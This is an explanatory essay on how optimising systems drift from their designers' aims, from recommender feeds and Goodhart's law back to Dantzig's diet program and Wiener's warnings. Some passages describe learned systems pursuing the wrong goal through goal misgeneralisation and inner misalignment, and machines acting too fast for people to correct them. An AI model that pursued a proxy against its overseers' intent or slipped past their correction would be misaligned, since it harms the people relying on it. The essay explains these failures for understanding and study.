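# Optimisation pressure and unintended outcomes in recommender and market systems

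## What does it mean for an optimising system to drift from its designers' intentions?

An optimising system is software that compares many possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure. Social networks use such systems to choose which posts each person sees, online shops to set prices, trading firms to decide when to buy and sell shares, and delivery companies to plan routes. The measure usually stands in for a goal that is harder to specify, such as a useful feed or a reliable delivery. Sometimes the software scores very well on the measure but serves the goal badly. A system has drifted when this gap between what it does and what its designers intended keeps growing.

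### Satisfied viewers and viewing time

Suppose a video service wants satisfied viewers. It has no way to look up how satisfied each viewer is with each video, but it records how long each person watches. So its engineers build software that picks whichever videos will maximise total viewing time. Viewing time is the system's objective function, the quantity that the software is built to maximise (or, in other systems, minimise). It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that the engineers use in place of the thing they want.

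The engineers also forbid the system from showing videos that break the law or channels that the viewer has blocked. Each of these rules is a constraint, a condition that any solution must meet however well it scores on the objective. The system leaves out a blocked channel even if the viewer would have watched it for hours.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high values of its objective. A service applies very little when it picks the best of ten videos, and a great deal when it searches billions, retrains its software constantly and tests every change for its effect on viewing time. The video that people watch longest out of ten is probably just a decent video. But some of the billions will keep people watching for reasons that have little to do with satisfaction, and a strong enough search will find them. Theorists have since described this tendency formally.

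In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it had previously optimised its search results and suggestions for views. This favoured videos that attracted clicks, often with suggestive thumbnails, over videos that people actually watched. The company switched to viewing time, including time spent on later videos in the same session, reasoning that when viewers watch for longer, this "signals to us that they're happier". Creators were optimising too, some by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish more of each one, and others by lengthening them in the hope of collecting more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire.

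Viewing time was also a flawed measure. One of the system's long-time builders wrote in a 2021 post for YouTube that "not all watchtime is equal", recalling nights when he stayed up watching random videos. By then YouTube had started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". YouTube's help pages now list "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the system's two goals, along with helping people find videos they want to watch.

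Asking viewers about every video would interrupt them too often. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches questionnaires to only about 0.5% of views for this reason. Viewers click on fewer than 2% of those, which gives less than one answer for every ten thousand views. By contrast, almost every view produces engagement data, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. YouTube deals with the shortage of answers by training a model to predict the star ratings people would have given, and it checks the predictions against real answers held out of training. The predicted rating is still a proxy for satisfaction, though probably a closer one than engagement.

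In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a deeper reason for relying on engagement. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthier public debate, but it cannot use these goals to choose which post to show someone at a given moment, because nobody has a good way of measuring the long-term effect of that single choice.

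### How the software learns and ranks

A modern recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, and its behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers start with a model, which is in effect a formula with a huge number of adjustable values. They feed it records of past behaviour, such as one person watching a particular video for four minutes. The model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and shifts the values slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the predictions become useful. If people who like certain tennis videos also tend to enjoy jazz, the model will pick up that pattern even if no engineer thought of it.

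Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to make actions that earn more reward more likely. A recommender trained this way shows some videos, receives a reward (say, the minutes watched over the rest of the evening) and adjusts. Because the reward can come late, the training can favour a video that earns little now but leads to more viewing afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes tests of the method on simulated users, whose interest in each topic ran from −1 to 1 and shifted with what they consumed. These users chose items by interest, but their satisfaction depended only on the item's quality, so they could choose an item that didn't satisfy them, as real viewers often do.

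Engineers can also limit how far such training goes. In a standard recipe that Li and colleagues set out, the software maximises

expected reward − β × (distance from a reference system)

where the distance measures how much the new system's choices differ from those of an older one. A large β keeps the new system close to the old. A small β lets it go wherever the reward leads, so β works as a dial for optimisation pressure.

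The model is one part of a longer pipeline. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the usual order of steps. The platform removes items that break its policies, gathers a set of promising candidates, scores each one for the user, and then reorders the list slightly, for instance to avoid repetition. The gathering step has to be quick and crude. According to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, YouTube's cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands.

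The scoring step is easiest to see in the documentation for the code behind the main feed of X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter. The software collects posts from accounts that the user follows and from everywhere else, then drops duplicates, posts from blocked authors and posts with words that the user has muted. Those filters are constraints. A model then predicts the probability of fifteen separate reactions to each remaining post, among them liking it, replying, sharing it, blocking its author and reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

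score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The software makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, then sorts the posts and shows the top of the list.

The designers' wishes can affect the ranking only through those weights. In an invented example, a like counts +1 and a report −10. Post A has an 8% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. Post B has a 12% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, and post A ranks first. If the weight on reports changes to −1, post A scores 0.079 and post B scores 0.11, so B ranks first, although the model's predictions haven't changed. Facebook has had trouble choosing weights like these.

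### Three gaps

People use "unintended" for at least three different failures, and it helps to give each its own name.

Misspecification is a gap between what the designers intended and the objective they wrote down. For example, YouTube's software was at first set to maximise views. It found videos that people clicked on, but views were a poor measure of whether a video was worth watching.

Misgeneralisation is a gap between the objective and what the system learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show that it can happen even when the objective is correct. A learned program does well in training, then competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a video game in which the software earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin and reaching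 the end of the level nearly always went together. The software learned to go to the end of the level, which no longer worked when the coin was somewhere else.

Recommenders have a milder version of the same trouble. People pay more attention to whatever is near the top of a page, so a model that learns from raw clicks can overrate videos that were merely shown there. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, list such biases in user feedback among the problems they faced with a large video platform's ranking system. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), they gave a small separate part of the model the position of each clicked video and the viewer's device, so that this part could account for the effect of position while the main part learned what viewers liked.

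In the AI safety literature, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses "outer alignment" for the match between the written objective and the programmers' intentions. It uses "inner alignment" for the match between that objective and what was learned, in the special case where the learned system itself searches for the best action according to some goal of its own. The distinction matters in practice because a better objective would fix YouTube's clickbait but not the failure in the coin game, where the objective was already right and the training levels were too similar.

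The remaining gap is a conflict of interest between the system's owner and its users or the public. For example, a booking site might put first whichever hotel pays it the largest commission. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) compare platforms' behaviour to a benchmark of independent advice and list fifteen other objectives that can pull recommendations away from it, including sponsorship, promotion of the platform's own offers, and keeping users engaged.

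Strictly, drift is a departure from what the designers meant, so only misspecification and misgeneralisation count. If the booking site's designers meant to rank hotels by commission, software that does so has not drifted. The traveller may well be worse off than with a buggy system designed to help travellers, and better engineering will only make this worse by making the software more effective at ranking by commission. Fixing the problem takes competition, regulation or a change of heart by the owner.

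Drift is harder to define because companies rarely have just one intention. In its 2012 post, YouTube gave three reasons for preferring viewing time: happier viewers, more engaged audiences for creators, and more chances for its partners to earn revenue. If someone watches until two in the morning and regrets it, the system has failed to make that viewer happier but has still given partners more chances to earn revenue.

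### Did the owner get what it wanted?

Some critics distrust the term "drift". If a company earns money from attention, hires engineers to increase it and succeeds, calling the result "unintended" sounds like an excuse. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) argues that business models drive feed designers' decisions, and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has accused YouTube of continuing to put engagement ahead of people's well-being while talking about satisfaction. Narayanan partly agrees, writing that platforms deliberately rely on quick, automatic reactions and treat a user's second thoughts as a problem to solve.

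The critics are right that profit explains many cases, but Narayanan doubts that it explains all of them, and his examples support him. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which even an owner who cared only about profit would not want. Facebook caught the effect only because it ran an unusually long experiment, and most changes are never tested for that long. Companies normally show a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else for a short time. This method works badly for harm that takes six months to appear, and it cannot detect harm that affects everyone, such as damage to an election, because the comparison group suffers it too.

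Business models also differ. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon complain that recommenders optimise metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly tied to what users care about. A Netflix engineer replied in the comments that his company has a financial reason to maximise subscriptions, not viewing, so its interests should match its customers' as long as people pay for what they want. This is a fair point about Netflix, but it applies less to services funded by advertising. The engineer also takes payment as proof that people want a service, much as YouTube once took viewing as proof that they were happy.

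So the cases have to be distinguished one by one, which is hard for outsiders. A user who sees an item at the top of a list usually cannot tell whether relevance, payment or the platform's own strategy put it there. Franck and Peitz call this distance between a visible design and the objective behind it an "inferential gap".

Internal documents can reduce uncertainty about what designers intended, especially if they predate any public complaint. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a young woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from eleven. As Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports, her lawyers produced a Meta document about attracting teenagers that read "we must bring them in as tweens". In another document, Meta staff wrote that 11-year-olds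 were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

These papers are strong evidence that Meta wanted very young users and knew it had them, but weaker evidence about harm. To show harm, her lawyers pointed to other documents, which they argued showed that senior people at both companies knew what their products were doing. The companies denied that science had shown social media to cause mental illness, and they stressed the abuse she had suffered at home. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. This repeats YouTube's reasoning from 2012, which fails when use is compulsive. The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her troubles and whether defective design had caused the distress. Those questions are separate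 from whether anyone had wanted that result. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

An owner's response to a known effect can be just as informative, provided that the fix means giving something up. When YouTube switched from optimising for clicks to viewing time, views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change, so it evidently did not want clickbait. But viewing time rose, so the episode cannot show whether YouTube cared about satisfaction for its own sake. Its later decision to demote tabloid-style videos cannot show this either. YouTube reports that viewing time then rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, so a company that cared only about viewing time would have done the same.

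By early 2021, Facebook had surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to tell them apart. According to Narayanan, the first model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. The spread of those posts may well have begun as drift. But after that decision, Facebook was knowingly accepting the posts that the stronger model would have suppressed and the weaker one let through, because removing them made people open the app less often.

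## Where did optimisation theory come from, and what did its founders see go wrong?

Facebook's engineers had to decide which quantity their software should maximise. Planners first faced that decision on a large scale in the 1930s and 1940s, when mathematicians and economists learned to calculate the best plan for a factory or an air force instead of relying on experience. Some of them soon noticed that the plan they had calculated to be best could be absurd.

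### From a plywood laboratory to the Pentagon

In the late 1930s, engineers from the laboratory of the Veneer Trust, a Soviet plywood organisation, asked Leonid Kantorovich how to use their machines efficiently. Kantorovich, a mathematics professor in Leningrad, saw a general problem behind the question and published a method for it in a 68-page booklet in 1939. According to Cottle, Johnson and Wets, in *George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)*, the booklet seems to have remained unknown until the late 1950s, even in the Soviet Union. Tjalling Koopmans, a Dutch economist working on Allied merchant shipping in Washington, developed related mathematics in 1942, but the authorities kept his paper secret.

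George Dantzig, who knew of neither man's work, started from a model of the American economy by the economist Wassily Leontief. Leontief's input-output table records how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its product. If people want more cars, the table shows how much more steel the car makers need, then how much more coal the steelworks need, and so on. In symbols,

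x = Ax + d

where x lists the total output of each industry, A is the table and d is what final customers want. Each industry must produce enough for the other industries and for those customers. Once d is known, the equation normally has only one solution, so there is nothing to choose.

Dantzig ran the US air force's combat analysis branch during the war. In *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990), he recalls learning about Leontief's table from a former colleague who phoned him at night. After the war the Pentagon asked him to mechanise its planning, and he thought of the table at once. But an air force can usually do a job in several ways, so many different plans will satisfy the equations, and he needed a way to choose one.

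Wartime planners had chosen between alternatives by following ground rules. In *Profile of George Dantzig*, Dantzig told Lustig that a big plan might involve hundreds of these rules, and that a typical one was to ask General Arnold which alternative he preferred. Dantzig replaced all the rules with an objective function, such as the number of sorties flown, and looked for the plan that maximised it. Other people had already looked for the cheapest way to ship goods or feed a man, so Dantzig overstated his originality when he told Lustig that nobody had known the idea of an objective function before. Cottle and colleagues more cautiously call it an innovation "in planning circles".

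### Why the best plan is at a corner

The economist George Stigler published the most famous early example in 1945. He wanted to find the cheapest diet that would give a 154-pound man enough of nine things, namely calories, protein, two minerals and five vitamins, using a list of 77 foods. This is a linear program:

minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ,₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each requirement i = 1, …, 9

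and xⱼ ≥ 0 for every food j.

Here xⱼ is the amount of food j, cⱼ is its price per unit, aᵢⱼ is how much of nutrient i one unit contains, and bᵢ is how much of that nutrient the man needs. The first line is the objective and the others are constraints. The program is linear because two pounds of beans cost twice as much as one pound and provide twice as much protein.

A smaller invented example shows how to solve it. Suppose there are only two foods. A unit of beans costs 2 cents and gives 2 units of protein and 1 of vitamin C, while a unit of cabbage costs 3 cents and gives 1 of protein and 3 of vitamin C. The man needs 8 units of protein and 9 of vitamin C. If we draw beans along the bottom of a graph and cabbage up the side, every diet is a point. Each requirement is a straight line, and the adequate diets lie on or above both lines. This region has three corners:

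| Beans | Cabbage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 18 cents |
| 3 | 2 | 12 cents |
| 0 | 8 | 24 cents |

Diets that cost the same also lie on a straight line. As we lower the cost, that line slides towards zero, and the last adequate diets it touches must be either a single corner or a whole edge, which includes two corners. So we only need to check the corners.

Dantzig's simplex method starts at one corner and follows an edge along which the cost falls. From the all-beans diet, each unit of cabbage replaces three units of beans with no loss of vitamin C, which saves 3 cents. After two such swaps, protein becomes the limit, at the corner that costs 12 cents. Going further means replacing each unit of beans with two of cabbage, which adds 4 cents to the cost, so the method stops.

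Stopping at that corner is safe because the region has no dents. If a cheaper diet existed elsewhere, a straight line to it would stay inside the region, and the cost would fall all the way along it. At least one edge leaving the corner would then have to lower the cost too.

The argument still works with 77 foods, although the region then has 77 dimensions and can't be drawn. A corner of Stigler's problem contains at most nine foods, one for each requirement, which partly explains why the cheapest diets are so monotonous. There are about 160 billion ways to choose nine foods from 77, too many to check one by one. Dantzig at first set the corner-to-corner method aside because he expected it to be too slow.

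Stigler had no such method, so he used substitution and good judgement. *The Stigler diet* (Collins, 2012) lists the year's food he chose at 1939 prices as 285 pounds of navy beans, 370 of wheat flour, 111 of cabbage and 23 of spinach, plus 57 cans of evaporated milk. The total cost was $39.93. Stigler did not claim that this was the minimum, but he gave reasons to think nobody could find a much cheaper diet.

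In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used Stigler's data to test the simplex method. The problem had nine equations and 77 unknowns. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators took about 120 man-days to solve it, and their answer was $39.69 a year. Stigler had missed the optimum by 24 cents, or 0.6%.

The clerks had calculated an exact answer from rough data. Stigler had pointed out that 100 grams of apple could contain anywhere from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C depending on the variety, even before storage or cooking changed the amount.

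### Decisions that follow one another

In the early 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman studied problems in which each decision changes the choices available later. He worked at RAND, a research organisation in California that did much of its work for the US Air Force. His method, dynamic programming, gives every situation a value, which is the best total that anyone can still collect from there. In a common modern form,

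V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s is the present situation, r is the immediate reward for taking action a, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the process has a last step, we can work out the values there first and then go backwards.

For example, suppose a video service can show one of two clips. The first brings 10 minutes of viewing now and leaves the viewer in a situation worth 20. The second brings 6 minutes now and leads to a situation worth 30. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 and the second 6 + 0.9 × 30 = 33, so the service should show the second.

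This calculation requires knowing in advance what each action leads to, and the number of possible situations quickly becomes unmanageable. Reinforcement learning grew out of attempts to avoid both difficulties. After each action, the software moves its estimate of V(s) slightly towards r + γV(s′). After many trials, the estimates can become good enough to guide its choices, even without a model of how viewers behave.

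Both methods take the reward r as given, so if r is a poor proxy, the error carries over into the value they assign to every earlier situation that can lead to that reward.

### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

Dantzig moved to RAND in 1952. When his doctor told him to lose weight, he decided to plan his meals with a linear program. He no longer cared about saving money, but diets left him hungry, so he changed the objective from minimising cost to maximising the feeling of being full. As a proxy for fullness, he used the weight of each food minus its water content. He entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer, limited himself to 1,500 calories a day, and told his wife Anne to cook whatever came out.

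The first optimal diet was a bit odd but edible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The food tables listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it.

The next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig dissolved four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit the drink out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes a day.

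The program's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would even make it to the hospital, so they limited the bran too. The menu after that was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of bran.

We can see why this kept happening by writing the program out:

maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

subject to k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ ≤ 1,500, the minimum for each nutrient, and xⱼ ≥ 0

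where wⱼ is the dry weight of one unit of food j and kⱼ is its calories. Apart from the nutrient minimums, the only thing that limits a food is the calorie budget, so xⱼ can be as large as 1,500/kⱼ. For a food with almost no calories this is enormous. If kⱼ is exactly zero and wⱼ is positive, xⱼ can grow for ever and the program has no maximum at all. Two hundred bouillon cubes fit the budget as long as each has no more than 7.5 calories.

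The missing condition is an upper bound, xⱼ ≤ uⱼ. But bounding one food doesn't change the objective. Once the nutrient minimums are met, the program allocates the spare calories to the food with the most dry weight per calorie, wⱼ/kⱼ. If Dantzig caps that food, the calories go to the next best one. So he discovered his omissions one at a time, in order of how much each could increase the objective.

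The vinegar came from an error in the data, and the bouillon from a constraint that nobody had thought to write down. The bran and molasses suggest a problem with the objective itself, because dry weight is a poor measure of fullness. The objective is also linear, so the two-hundredth bouillon cube adds as much to the score as the first.

Dantzig published this story almost forty years later, and his versions differ. In his interview with Lustig, there were only "a couple of gallons" of vinegar, he began with five cubes instead of four, and the limit was two cubes instead of three. The amounts are therefore unreliable, and his claim that this was how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming may be too. But both versions include the vinegar followed by the 200 cubes, and the algebra shows that such a program would behave this way.

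Dantzig's colleague Ray Fulkerson had been sceptical from the start, objecting that they solved models to produce schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves". Dantzig found the mistake at breakfast because he had to drink the bouillon himself. A planner who makes schedules for other people might not hear about a mistake for a long time, particularly if it is less obvious than 500 gallons of vinegar.

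Anne read through the menus, kept the ideas she liked and put Dantzig on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds. She relied on her own judgement, roughly as the generals had before Dantzig replaced their ground rules. Those rules were slow and subjective, but a general using them would presumably have noticed that the vinegar was a mistake.

### Hitch and the wrong question

Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, thought his profession was careless about objectives. Operations research, the new field that applied mathematics to military and business decisions, had good techniques for finding the best plan. But in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complains that analysts usually defined "best" by taking "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". If that function was wrong, they were answering the wrong question, even if their calculations were correct.

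Hitch's title refers to one part of an organisation optimising its own piece of the work. His colleague Roland McKean explained the danger of this in a lecture the same year, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953). In his example, a delivery department looks for the cheapest way to get machine parts to customers within 48 hours. It may well find it and still reduce the firm's profits, for instance because its choice of lorries raises another department's transport costs. McKean thought government offices were in a worse position because they had no profits to check against and might judge themselves by letters written per typist.

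He also told a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judged his progress by how quickly he was gaining on the car in front. When the car sped away, the policeman concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off.

Dantzig added constraints until the answers looked sensible. Hitch (1956) warns against this approach in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, using an example from submarine warfare. Suppose the navy wants to minimise the chance that enemy submarines will get through the screen of escorts around its ships. The best solution is to keep every ship in harbour. If the analyst forbids that, the next best is an extremely dense screen, but then there are only enough escorts for a few screens, and perhaps too few ships can cross the Atlantic. The analyst could add another constraint, but Hitch advised distrusting any criterion that repeatedly needs such repairs and looking for one that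 fits the higher purpose, which here was to get ships across.

This is good advice for the navy and would have helped Dantzig too, but it's harder to follow when the higher purpose is vague. McKean admitted that even "maximise profits" has no clear meaning when one policy pays more this year, another pays more later, and a third pays more on average but might ruin the firm. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept and how long to wait. He also warned that some partial optimisations might give worse results than flipping coins, and that nobody could prove that partial optimisation generally leads in the right direction.

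### Good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, questioned whether people optimise. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows almost everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon doubted that this described anyone. In 1956 he wrote that living things adapt well enough to "satisfice", or reach a good enough result, but do not, in general, optimise.

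To satisfice is to set a level that counts as good enough and take the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of $400,000 or more without trying to work out the most any buyer would pay.

Simon meant satisficing mainly as a description of how creatures with limited information and time choose, but it also suggests a reason to stop searching early. If Dantzig had started from ordinary meals and accepted the first one that met his requirements, he would almost certainly have stopped before reaching the vinegar solution. Satisficing can still lead to a bad choice if the requirements are badly chosen, and the result depends a lot on where the search begins.

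### When people know the measure

Unlike Dantzig's bouillon cubes, employees can react to an objective, and in 1956 V. F. Ridgway collected cases in which they did. Martin, an accounting professor who has summarised Ridgway's article, describes an employment office that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held a lot of quick interviews and found jobs for very few people. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, so towards the end of the month they picked easy ones while more urgent cases waited. In factories, managers who wanted to set monthly production records neglected repairs.

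Ridgway considered two remedies. An organisation can use several measures at once, but then each employee has to guess how much of one to give up for another. It can instead combine the measures into a weighted total, much as X's feed adds up predicted likes and reports. The Air Force had tried such a composite, and Ridgway associated it with low morale and antagonism between crews.

A measure can affect people's behaviour even when no reward depends on it. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports Ridgway's argument that people tend to treat whatever their managers count as the important part of the job, although the managers may only have wanted information. His argument predates the related idea now called Goodhart's law. Ridgway's cases show that such effects occurred, but not how often, or whether the organisations would have done better without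 any figures. He called quantitative measures undoubtedly useful.

### The purpose put into the machine

By 1960 IBM had a program that learned to play checkers. It scored positions by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and adjusted the weights after studying earlier games. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play the program could beat the man who had written it. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, took this as proof that people could lose full control of machines they had made.

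The program was clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because it used the same strategy in every phase of the game and that strategy suited a crowded board. The rules of checkers had not changed, and winning was still the right goal. The failure resembles the misgeneralisation in the coin game.

Wiener was more worried about wrong goals. He expected that learning machines would help to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, a machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

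Wiener added to Hitch's warning that people may not have time to correct a bad objective. They can correct one if they notice its effects soon enough, as Dantzig did from one day to the next. But a fast machine may finish before anyone understands its actions, and an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to press it. When people cannot step in, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

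Apart from the checkers program, his evidence consisted of imagined cases and old stories, including the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. These cases and stories illustrate his reasoning, but they can't be used to estimate how likely such failures are.

### Did the 1940s narrow our idea of reason?

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes about this period in *The Irrational Decision* (2026). The Living Library's *The Irrational Decision* describes his argument that the mathematicians of the 1940s, while trying to design computers that could act as ideal rational agents, settled on a peculiar definition of rationality that treats every decision as a statistical question of risk. Recht thinks this definition has since spread to medicine, public policy and everyday life, where it often doesn't fit. But he also writes, in passages quoted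 in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, that optimisation has "sweet spots", such as the design of computer chips, which engineers can seal off and control completely.

The same review, which is enthusiastic, gives the example of a town that can afford either a playground or a fire station. An optimiser could choose between them if somebody supplied a weight for each, but the townspeople disagree about those weights. Back of Mind's *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, also favourable, points out that once people have agreed on a measure, any decision that differs from the optimiser's counts as worse by definition, so the evidence will always seem to be against the optimiser's critics.

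Kun (2026), a mathematician and programmer, agrees with much of this but argues that Recht blames the wrong thing. Most of the book's examples of things going wrong come from public policy and medicine, and people could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. In his view, computing is peripheral in a book that is supposed to be about it. The early history partly supports him. The mistakes of Ridgway's interviewers, and of a navy that keeps its ships in harbour, don't require a computer. But Dantzig's 500 foods would have been a huge job for clerks with desk calculators, and Wiener's argument depends entirely on speed. Computers let people pursue a wrong objective much further before anybody looks at the result, although they did not create the problem.

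The early warnings also make it hard to say that everyone in the period shared one narrow idea of reason. Hitch and McKean criticised careless objectives from inside RAND within six years of the simplex method, and Simon questioned the ideal of the perfect optimiser soon afterwards. People in the field raised these doubts almost from the start, even if many who later used its methods ignored them.

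Kun also objects to Recht's implication, as he reads it, that computing power is enough once a goal is clear, measurable and stable. Kun works on compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for a machine. A good translation is correct, runs fast and uses little memory and power, all of which engineers can measure. Yet they improve the translation one part at a time, mostly by rules of thumb, because searching for the best translation of a whole program would take too long.

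## Why can pursuing a measurable target harder make the real result worse?

Hitch and McKean worried about objectives that were wrong from the start. In the 1970s a British economist and an American psychologist noticed that even a good measure can stop working once people rely on it. Theorists have since described several ways this happens, and in simple cases they can calculate how far it is safe to push a proxy.

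### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate a formula for how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The formula fitted British data well, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. If the formula was reliable, officials could manage the amount of money through interest rates instead.

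The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the formula had failed for the broad measure of money that the Bank preferred. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart put much of the blame on the rule change, which had freed banks to compete for deposits. Banks offered such good rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Similar formulas failed in most developed countries around this time, and Goodhart noticed that the measure each central bank had chosen to watch almost always failed worst. In 1975 he joked in a footnote that any pattern found in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

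Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to test whether social programmes work, proposed a related law in the same decade. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In Texarkana, private contractors earned more if their pupils' test scores rose, so they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be a good guide to what children know if teachers aimed at general competence. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

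The two laws describe different events. The contractors were gaming a measure that determined their pay. The British banks were responding to new rules, not trying to fool anybody, and the formula had worked partly because of how they behaved before those rules.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish at least four mechanisms behind such failures.

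Regressional Goodhart happens when a proxy contains some error, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a trading firm tests a thousand trading rules on last year's prices and keeps the most profitable one. That rule is probably better than average, but some of its profit was probably luck, so it will tend to earn less next year.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a range where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among people who watch a video service for up to an hour a day, those who watch more may well like it more, but someone who watches for ten hours doesn't necessarily like it most. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply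 when a system becomes more powerful.

Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Satisfied viewers watch for longer, so viewing time is a rough guide to satisfaction. But if the service plays the next video automatically, viewing time will rise even when the viewer has fallen asleep.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with aims of their own. If an online shop ranks products by rating, some sellers will buy fake reviews. Manheim and Garrabrant regard adversarial Goodhart as the mechanism closest to Campbell's law.

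The mechanisms often occur together, and a fix for one may not help with another. For example, if a shop waits until each product has 500 reviews, errors in honest reviews will mostly cancel out, but a determined seller can buy more fake ones.

### Choosing the best of a million

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to work through in numbers. Let V be the true value of an option, and let M be its proxy score:

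M = V + E

where E is an error that has nothing to do with V. Suppose both V and E follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and average zero. The true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, so the errors are typically twice as large as the differences we care about. We choose the option with the highest M. On average, this happens:

| Number of options | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | Highest true value available |
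|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.17 | 4.86 |

The winner's true value is, on average, only a fifth of its proxy score, because differences in true value account for 1/(1 + 4) of the variance in M. The winner's true value still rises with the number of options, but slowly, because the highest of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly like √(2 ln n). Going from a thousand options to a million adds only 0.72 to the winner's true value.

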